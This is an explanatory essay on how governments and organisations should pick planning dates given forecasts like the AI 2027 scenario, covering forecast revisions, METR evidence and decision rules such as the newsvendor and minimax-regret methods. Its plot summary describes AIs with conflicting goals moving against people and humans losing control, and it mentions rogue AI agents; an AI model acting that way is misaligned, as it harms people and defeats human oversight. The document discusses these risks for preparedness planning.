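# Planning for short AI timelines: when an early scenario should serve as the planning baseline

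## Scenario forecasts, median dates and planning baselines

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, which its authors consider plausible and which can later be checked against events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario forecast about artificial intelligence, published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In the story, AI overtakes human experts during 2027. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but that it would probably happen later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

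Governments, companies and funders that take an early scenario seriously have to decide whether to use its date in their planning baseline even when a later date is more likely. A planning baseline is the set of assumptions, including a date, that an organisation's main plan has to work under. A ministry that plans for 2027 will favour measures that work quickly, and some of that effort may be wasted if the forecast events don't happen by then. Planning for 2035 gives it time for slower and more thorough measures, but these may come too late.

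### What AI 2027 depicts

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, summarises the scenario's plot. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself. Each improvement helps build better AI, which passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by early 2028. The US government turns the AI companies into something like defence contractors. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety as they race. Machines run most of the economy by about 2029. If the AIs have goals that conflict with human ones, they could move against people as early as 2030. If they do not, power ends up with a small group of company owners and officials. The published text has two endings. In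 one the race continues, and in the other the leading developers slow down.

The authors' own dates have since moved closer to the story's. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past.

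Other observers are less sure. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter real-world tasks than the scenario projected. The puzzle of April 2025 has therefore largely disappeared for the people who wrote the scenario, but it remains for a planner who gives weight to other forecasters.

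### Mode, median and percentile

Arrival here means the moment AI reaches a named milestone, and a date means little until the milestone is clear. The AI Futures Project uses several milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A more demanding one is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord prefers to ask about transformative AI, which he defines as AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. One person can consistently give quite different dates for these milestones.

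A forecaster who is unsure of the date can spread 100% of probability over the possible years. The mode is the single year with the largest share. The median is the year by which half the probability has accrued, so that arrival is as likely before it as after it. Percentiles generalise the median: by the 10th percentile a tenth of the probability has accrued, and by the 90th, nine tenths. (Alexander called *AI 2027* an "80th percentile fast scenario", which ranks futures by speed. On a scale of dates, that corresponds to the 20th percentile.)

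In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord applied these measures to one of Kokotajlo's own forecasts, for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, began in 2027 and ended some time after 2050.

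The most likely year for an event can be one by which the event will probably not have happened. For example, an event might have a 20% chance of occurring in any year, as long as it has not occurred already. The chance that it occurs in the second year is then 16%, because there is only an 80% chance that it did not occur in the first, and the chance for the third year is 12.8%. The first year, at 20%, is therefore the mode, although the event will probably happen later. The cumulative chance is 48.8% after three years and 59% after four, so the median falls in the fourth year. The 90th percentile falls in the eleventh.

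Kokotajlo's curve rises to a peak before it declines, but the same thing happens. Arrival cannot lie in the past, so the probability before the peak is confined to a few years, while the probability after it can stretch over decades. This makes the distribution right-skewed. The cumulative probability is 27% by 2028 and reaches 50%, the median, by 2030. It then takes more than twenty years to reach 90%.

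The pattern also appears in forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90th percentile October 2070. He could have put the 90th percentile a century later without changing his mode or his median. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the most likely year and still disagree about how likely a long wait is.

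Ord also divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, a unit closer to the periods over which governments plan. The last column adds up his figures.

| Period of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | 100% |

Ord calls the milestone "transformative AI" in this passage, though the curve is Kokotajlo's for expert-level AI. On these numbers, the next term is the most likely one, but a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. There is a 28% chance that the milestone would arrive earlier and a 37% chance that it would arrive later.

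The median also hides how wide a forecast is. Ord complains that almost anyone who hears "four years" will understand something like "between three and five years", when Kokotajlo meant that arrival might come within one year or after more than 25. Kokotajlo has shortened his dates since March 2026, so the table no longer gives his current view, but it still shows how wide a forecast can be even from someone known for expecting AI early. Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred.

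### Four uses of a scenario

A planner can use a scenario as a prediction, a planning baseline, the basis of a contingency plan, or a stress test. These uses are easy to confuse, partly because the same document can serve all four.

Kokotajlo and colleagues offered *AI 2027* as a prediction and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's first year with events and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The date and the details of the plot are separate predictions. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said he would give perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story, because any specific claim of that kind is unlikely. Press coverage tended to omit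 such qualifications. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quoted Kokotajlo as predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", without giving a probability.

Adopting the scenario as a planning baseline is a decision about preparation, and it doesn't require believing that the scenario will come true. Emergency planners do something similar when they prepare for a reasonable worst case, the most severe version of a risk that they judge plausible enough to prepare for. The choice of baseline affects which measures can be ready in time, because each has a lead time between the decision and the point when it works. For example, a regulator might need three years to recruit and train a team of AI inspectors. If it decides at the end of 2026 and its baseline is arrival in 2027, the team cannot be ready, and the regulator has to find something quicker,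 such as borrowing specialists from another agency. With a baseline of 2032, it can build the team and have two years to spare.

A contingency plan prepares an organisation for a case that its main plan does not assume. The same regulator might plan for 2032 but draft emergency powers now for ministers to use if AI advanced much faster than expected. The early scenario then affects what the regulator keeps in reserve, but not how it spends most of its budget.

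In a stress test, the planner takes a plan made on other assumptions and works through how it would fare in the scenario. Our regulator would ask at what point its 2032 plan fails if the events of *AI 2027* occur. The scenario must be plausible and detailed, but nobody has to agree on its probability. GO-Science, the British government's science office, designed the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* for testing and developing policies, so it left out any policy response by the UK government. It expects the real future to mix elements of them. Departments can also use the scenarios for contingency planning and early warning, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

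The AI Futures Project has moved towards this use in its later work. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and seeing where the story runs into difficulty. The team then tried this on its own recommendations. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an international deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The team calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They are uncertain how much time remains and chose a timeline because a concrete scenario needs one, so the date in the title is not a forecast.

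Whichever use a planner chooses, the harm from a wrong date depends on the measures that follow from it. No-regret measures are worth taking whether arrival is early or late. A hedge helps mainly if arrival is early and does little harm otherwise. A bet also helps if arrival is early, but does real damage otherwise. For the regulator, drafting emergency powers is probably a hedge, while dismissing its long-term research staff to fund a one-year crash programme would be a bet.

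### Four positions on the date

Some people favor planning on the early scenario because they expect their efforts to have the most leverage if advanced AI arrives early, when few others have prepared. Leverage here means how much a given effort improves the outcome if advanced AI arrives at a given time. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project makes the more modest claim that people should be prepared for advanced AI to come soon because it might.

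Another approach is to plan on the median. The planner builds the main plan around the date that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive before or after. This gives an organisation one date to work to, and treats being too early and being too late as errors of the same kind.

Ord argues for planning around the whole distribution of arrival dates. Because experts cannot agree on the probabilities, a situation known as deep uncertainty, he concludes that planners should take every credible date seriously, preparing for early arrival while also doing work that is useful only if arrival is late. Zvi similarly argues that a single plan must not assume more time than 2027 allows and must include a fallback in case the crucial events come later.

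The remaining position is to plan around capability triggers instead of dates. A trigger is an observable event that planners agree in advance will change the plan, such as an AI system passing a specified test. The Centre for Future Generations comes close to this position when it calls for policy processes that can rapidly evaluate and adapt rules as capabilities evolve. Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contain a threshold of this kind for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' report on Anthropic that the company appeared to have already crossed that threshold.

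## What the authors of AI 2027 forecast, and what probability their scenario carries

A planner considering an early scenario needs to know how likely its date is, and can start with what its authors believe. *AI 2027* is one such scenario, and its authors have revised their dates four times in nineteen months. Their forecasts also vary by author and milestone.

### The forecasts at publication

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, was 2027 when the project began in the summer of 2024. By publication it had moved to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". The other authors, including Alexander, had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s, and expected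 automation to go more slowly than in the story.

Alexander's post calls the scenario an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance and is the closest the post comes to giving a probability. He offered the phrase as a loose description for a team whose members disagreed, not as a calculated estimate.

These dates were not unusual at the time. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by a single author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared them with forecasts on two public platforms, Metaculus and Manifold. Both sets of forecasts peaked around the end of 2027 and had a median in 2031, although they were for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which is not quite the same milestone.

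On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was their modal year, not their median. An organisation that took the title as their expected date would therefore have been planning on a date that even Kokotajlo, who expected the shortest timelines of the group, thought was probably too early.

### How the dates have moved

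The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts from publication to the latest update. The milestone varies, so only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that overtakes human experts | 2028 | 2031 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | – |
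| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Around the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI had moved from 2028 to 2030, the figure that Ord used. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. The main evidence was METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They had thought that this length was doubling every 5.5 months. After seeing newer models, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5.

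Part of the April change came from Kokotajlo lowering his requirement for an automated coder. He had assumed it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by roughly six months at four months per doubling.

In August Lifland and colleagues added a method that does not use time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.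 That gives May 2028. (The authors expect the doublings themselves to get somewhat faster, which this simple version leaves out.)

The forecast date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 today, with Kokotajlo's other two numbers, gives a date of May 2029. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a much higher uplift and faster growth, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. That doubling time, with Kokotajlo's uplift of 2, gives November 2027. The employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but Lifland and colleagues point out that this would distort the growth rate only if the overestimate were growing.

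### How fast events have moved against the scenario

The authors have also compared the scenario with actual events. Their first grading, for 2025, put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At a 65% pace, a year of actual progress equals just under eight months of progress in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues repeated the comparison in August 2026 and got 70–90%.

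In AI 2027, coding is fully automated in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months and happen in March 2028. That matches the April 2026 update, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues said that a 65% pace would bring the automated coder in 2028. The scenario's AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027, about 27 months after publication. For that to happen before the end of 2027, events would have to move at no less than 82% of the scenario's pace. This figure is close to the middle of the August range, so on this evidence alone the scenario's year was still possible but far from certain.

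The average combines very different measures. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of its predicted level in the first grading. The 65% figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which provide little direct evidence of how useful AI is in practice. Revenue at the leading AI companies was 80% of the predicted level, though one of the scenario's authors replied that it had since passed the prediction.

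The criticism about uplift matters more for the date. In the scenario, AI research speeds up because AI does more and more of it, and data centres contribute only indirectly. If the real world matched the scenario on construction and benchmarks but not on uplift, it would fall further behind the scenario each month. Naam reports a similar shortfall in data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real research tasks that the company's AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the scenario.

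### Disputes about the timelines model

The forecast published with the scenario relied partly on a mathematical model to predict the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal criticized this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A main objection was to the assumption, used in part of the model, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

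If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, wherever it starts. Suppose that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10,000 hours. The curve reaches that level in 34 months from a starting horizon of one hour, and in 39 months from one minute. A starting horizon one-sixtieth as long thus delays the result by only five months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would delay the result by about 27 months.

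In titotal's view, the authors had not justified this curve, and it fit past data poorly. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the work, but replied that the updated models still gave about a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. That probability is substantial, but it does not settle the dispute, because it is only as reliable as the models' assumptions about the shape of the curve.

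Thomas Kwa later raised a related problem with the authors' newer model, which they released at the end of 2025. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, he observed that one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether the doublings speed up, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Its core is an equation for how fast software improves:

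S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is its rate of growth. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much additional labour and computing power help, while β sets how much harder each further improvement becomes. As software and computing power grow, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100%.

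The important term is L / (1 − f). Humans work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI takes over half of all tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining task. If it takes over 99%, a hundred times as many are available. Kwa assumed f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of between 1.33 and 2. More efficient software then automates more tasks, which frees more people to improve the software.

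Kwa's median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032. To be conservative, he assumed that the time horizon never grows faster than exponentially, that AI never automates all research, and that progress on one task cannot make up for delays on another. The results depend most on β and on how readily better software leads to more automation. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year, but he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

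His work therefore supports AI 2027's broad claim that AI will automate AI research fairly soon, but it gives much less support to 2027 as the date. Kwa chose assumptions that would make his dates later, though, so a planner shouldn't treat 2032 as a neutral correction. He also wrote before the evidence that prompted the authors' latest revision.

### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

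The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They looked at an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

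METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Four fifths of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the estimate by Lifland and colleagues that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They put this five months ahead of the scenario, which reaches the same point in about April 2027. If AI were responsible for only half of the acceleration, the 1.7 would fall to 1.45. If the ratio were 1.1, METR's lowest figure, there would be almost no acceleration to attribute to AI.

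The result surprised the authors. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high, and the authors have not yet found a firm explanation. Zvi thinks they were wrong to be surprised. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before the METR report.

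Lifland and colleagues tried several methods to get from the speed-up to a date. One extrapolates research taste, an AI's judgement about which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles, and gives late 2027. A third uses the speed-up that employees report, and gives mid-2028. The full model, limited to the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. When they also required those futures to match the much smaller speed-up of 1.2 that they estimate for May 2026, the dates became later.

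The methods agree fairly well, but most of them draw on evidence about one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Outsiders also cannot check the most important part of that evidence, which Mother Jones reports Anthropic redacted on the grounds that it was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Zvi notes that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Bottlenecks are what would most plausibly stop the acceleration. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

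The November forecast is thus better informed than the one from April 2025, but much less stable than a single percentage makes it look. Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher by about three years because of one report, and another report or the release of the redacted pages could lead him to move it back.

### The date and the story

The chance that expert-level AI arrives in 2027 is different from the chance that *AI 2027* comes true. Suppose that its plot has ten steps, that each is 80% likely, and that none affects any other. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 11%. Any story with this much detail is unlikely as a whole, even if every step in it is plausible. (Real steps are often linked, and a world that takes one of them may be more likely to take the next, so the true figure could be higher.)

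Most of the steps in the scenario have little effect on the date. Expert-level AI could still arrive in 2027 if China failed to steal the leading model, if the White House ignored AI altogether, or if the AIs ended up with goals other than those in the story. Judging by what he told AXRP, Lifland thinks their goals probably would be different. In the MIRI essay, for example, the author rejects the idea of one company being well ahead of the rest, expects China to steal less and later, and finds the slowdown ending wildly optimistic. He still thinks humans are most likely to lose control in 2028, only slightly later than in the scenario.

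However events unfold, AI must become very good at coding and at choosing experiments before research can continue without people. If there were a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by mid-2027, and then a 50% chance of getting from there to expert-level AI by the end of the year, the chance of meeting the date would be 25%, regardless of what the US and Chinese governments did. A planner would have reason to lower that estimate given evidence of a bottleneck in AI research, but not because the scenario's politics seem far-fetched.

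The MIRI essay also objects to the date itself. AI 2027 was written one period at a time, by asking what was most likely to happen next. People who plan building work or software this way usually finish late, an error known as the planning fallacy. Each step looks manageable, but something unexpected happens along the way. The essay's examples include tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan and strict new laws. Unexpected events can also speed progress up, but the author thinks none can do so by as much as the worst can slow it down.

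For example, a scenario might have ten independent steps in a row, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking five. The most likely length of each step is two months, so a story built from those lengths lasts 20 months. However, the chance that all ten steps are that quick is only 0.6%. On average four of them take five months, and the median and the most likely total are both 32 months. The 20-month story is therefore too fast even as an estimate of the most likely total.

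Lifland answers that 2027 did not come from adding up likely steps. He and his colleagues call it their mode, meaning the most likely year in their separate forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Those forecasts allow for delays, which is why their medians were later than 2027. The objection is therefore strong against reading the date directly off the plot, and weaker against the published probabilities. Events ran slower than the story in both gradings, which is some evidence that the objection holds for the plot. METR's estimate is evidence to the contrary, but it covers only the speed-up due to AI at one company.

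### The probability to carry forward

For planning, the scenario's date comes down to whether AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive by the end of 2027. The authors currently put the probability at 35–65%, provided that nobody slows development. Zvi gives less than 50% to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and his probability for this more demanding milestone should be lower. Kwa did not publish a probability for 2027, but a median of 2032 for a similar milestone suggests about 5–10%.

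A planner with no special reason to trust one side could average 50%, the middle of the authors' range, and 10% to get 30%. The planner must then allow for a deliberate slowdown, which the authors leave out. A one in five chance that governments or companies delay arrival past 2027 would reduce the 30% to 24%. After the same adjustment, a planner who relies entirely on the authors and takes the top of their range would get 52%, while one who relies entirely on the slower model would get 8%.

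A reasonable probability to use is therefore about 25%, with a range from roughly 10% to 50%. This is close to the one in five that Alexander's phrase implied in April 2025, when the scenario's year was much further away. An automated coder by the same date is more probable because it is an easier milestone. In August, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not, while Lifland's median date was more than two years after the deadline.

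## Choosing the date to be ready by

To choose a date to be ready by, an organisation needs to consider how bad it would be to prepare too early or too late, as well as how likely each mistake is. Suppose there is a 25% chance that expert-level AI arrives by the end of 2027. An organisation that prepares for that date will probably be early, while one that waits has a one in four chance of being late.

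A national agency setting up an AI emergency response team has to prepare without knowing when a threat will appear, as experts already do in counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrows from those fields and describes the task as detecting and preparing for urgent national security threats from AI. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that emergency protocols could limit the damage if people lost control of an advanced model. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the British government's 2026 Budget provides £40m for a similar body, a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

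Suppose that the agency's team costs £10m a year, so that £40m would pay for four years. The agency wants it to be ready when expert-level AI arrives. (Serious incidents could happen before then, and an agency that worries about those should use a forecast for an easier milestone.)

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers have studied this kind of choice as the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many customers will come. If a copy costs £1 and sells for £4, each unsold copy loses £1 and each missed sale loses £3. Because a missed sale loses more, the seller does best by stocking enough to meet demand on 75% of days, even though that leaves unsold papers on most days.

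The agency is unsure about the arrival date rather than the number of customers. Let c_early be the cost of each year the team is ready before arrival, and c_late the cost of each year after arrival that it is not ready. Let F be the probability that arrival happens by the planned ready date.

Now suppose the agency considers being ready one month later. With probability 1 − F, the AI has still not arrived, and the agency saves a month of paying a team with nothing to respond to. With probability F, the AI is already here, and the country goes another month without the team. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

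(1 − F) × c_early > F × c_late

For very early dates F is close to zero, so waiting saves money. As the date moves later F rises, and the two sides become equal when

F = c_early / (c_early + c_late)

The agency should be ready by the date when the cumulative probability of arrival reaches F. If each year of being late is as bad as each year of being early, F is 50% and the right date is the median. If each year of being late is nine times as bad, F is 10% and the right date is the 10th percentile.

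To use the rule, the agency needs to estimate the cost of being late. It might expect three serious incidents a year after arrival, each doing £100m of damage, and think that a trained team would prevent 30% of that damage. A year without the team would then cost £90m, nine times the cost of an idle year. If the team would prevent only 10% of the damage, a year's delay costs £30m and F rises to 25%.

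The best single number to take from a forecast depends on how much harm different errors do. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the median is best when the harm is proportional to the size of the error and the same in both directions, and another percentile is best when errors in one direction do more harm. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best number is the mean, which the long right tail of an AI forecast would pull well past the median. In Gneiting's simulation, a forecaster who knew exactly how the data arose and reported the mean each day had a slightly higher average absolute error than one who gave the same very low number every day.

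The mode is a much weaker choice of planning date. It is the best choice only if every miss is equally bad, whether by one year or by twenty. An agency that plans for 2027 only because it is the most likely year is assuming this, and the assumption makes no sense for a response team.

Electricity companies face a similar problem when they decide how much reserve to hold in case renewable power falls short. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the best level of protection as a percentile of the forecast, set by the user's ratio of costs to losses. In experiments on the newsvendor problem, however, people tend to depart from this kind of rule by ordering too close to average demand. An agency relying on instinct may likewise choose a date too close to the middle of its forecast, even when its ratio of costs to losses implies an earlier or later one.

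### What a planning date assumes about costs

The agency may not trust its estimate of £90m. It can instead start from a proposed date and work out how costly lateness would have to be for that date to be right. Rearranging the rule gives

c_late / c_early = (1 − F) / F

The table applies this to Kokotajlo's distribution from March 2026 and to Ord's own. In his article for Forethought, Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and the table uses that figure for 2031.

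| Forecast | Ready date | Probability of arrival by then | Required cost of lateness, relative to earliness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 10% | 9 |
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 27% | 2.7 |
| Kokotajlo | 2030 | 50% | 1 |
| Ord | 2029 | 10% | 9 |
| Ord | 2031 | 20% | 4 |
| Ord | 2038 | 50% | 1 |

The two forecasters' medians are eight years apart, but their 10th percentiles are only about two years apart. If lateness is nine times as costly as earliness, the agency should be ready in 2027 on Kokotajlo's numbers and in 2029 on Ord's. It would gain little from settling which of them is right. If the two mistakes cost the same, the forecasts give 2030 and 2038, and the disagreement matters a great deal. (Part of the gap comes from the milestones, because Ord's requires AI to be changing the world already.)

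The cost ratio can therefore matter as much as the forecast. On Ord's distribution, lowering the ratio from 9 to 1 moves an agency's date by nine years. Keeping the ratio at 1 and switching to Kokotajlo's forecast would move it by less. Yet people have put far more work into forecasting AI than into estimating what a year's delay in any particular preparation would cost.

The more recent estimate gives a 25% chance that AI will arrive by the end of 2027. On that estimate, it makes sense to be ready by then if being late would be at least three times as bad as being early. If the chance were 10%, being late would have to be at least nine times as bad, and if it were 50%, at least equally bad. A planner can therefore justify the date without believing that AI will probably arrive by then, but has to believe that being late would be several times as bad as being early.

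The rule leaves out lead time, so it can also produce a date the agency cannot meet. The agency should then start immediately and settle for a less capable version of the team that it can set up sooner.

### A single large loss

The newsvendor rule assumes that each year of lateness does about the same damage. This suits a steady run of incidents, but the agency may be more worried about one disaster soon after the AI arrives, which a team that was ready a year later could not prevent. In that case, the agency suffers the same loss, L, however late it is.

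Readiness then works like insurance that the agency renews each year. Let A be the cost of being ready for one year, and let h be the probability that the AI arrives during that year, given that it has not arrived before. Paying for the year prevents an expected loss of h × L. The agency should therefore pay whenever

h > A / L

Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. Under the yearly rule, a 20% chance justifies any precaution that costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent, so the mayor is wrong to ignore the volcano even though it probably won't erupt.

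For AI, Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, which was slightly less than three years away when Ord published the figure. If the risk was the same each year, it was about 11% a year, because an 89% chance of getting through each year leaves about a 72% chance of getting through the whole period. The loss therefore has to be more than about nine times the annual cost, or at least £91m for a team that costs £10m a year.

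On the same distribution, the yearly chance is about 15% during the next presidential term, if AI has not arrived before the term begins, and about 10% during the one after that. The required loss therefore falls from £91m to about £65m, then rises to £97m. If the agency thought that L was £80m, it would do best to wait until 2029, pay for a team for four years and then disband it. In practice an agency cannot hire and dismiss specialists so neatly, but the example shows that preparing for AI can become less urgent after the yearly chance peaks.

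Ord's forecast of a one in five chance over five years works out to about 4.4% a year, so the required loss is about 23 times the annual cost, or £230m. With a 25% chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027, and roughly a year to go, the required loss is only four times the annual cost, or £40m. The forecasts differ much more under this yearly rule than at the 10th percentile, because the rule depends on the risk in the coming year, which is where people with short and long timelines disagree most.

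L is the loss that readiness would prevent, which may be far less than the total damage. If a disaster would cost £1bn and the team would reduce the damage by 5%, L is £50m. That would justify the team under the 25% estimate, but not under Kokotajlo's March distribution or Ord's.

### Choosing without probabilities

Planners who do not trust any of these probabilities can instead use minimax regret, which needs only a list of scenarios and the loss from each option in each scenario. An option's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the loss from the best option for that scenario. The planner finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the option for which this is smallest.

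Suppose the AI could arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2036, and the agency could be ready in any of those years. Each year the agency is early counts as a loss of 1, and each year it is late counts as a loss of 4. The best option in each scenario is to be ready in the year of arrival, which has a loss of 0, so each option's regret equals its loss.

| Ready date | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2031 | Arrival in 2036 | Largest regret |
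|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2028 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 2031 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 2036 | 32 | 20 | 0 | 32 |

The agency should choose 2028. If each year of lateness meant a loss of 2 instead of 4, the largest regret for 2031 would fall to 6 while that for 2028 stayed at 8, so the agency should choose 2031 instead. The agency therefore still has to estimate losses, even though this method uses no probabilities.

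Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, say the rule appeals to public bodies because it is cautious and gives officials a clear procedure that protects them from accusations of favouritism. It also avoids a flaw in the simpler rule of minimising the largest cost. Under that rule, a disaster that is terrible whatever the planner does can determine which option is chosen, even if the options barely differ in their effect on it.

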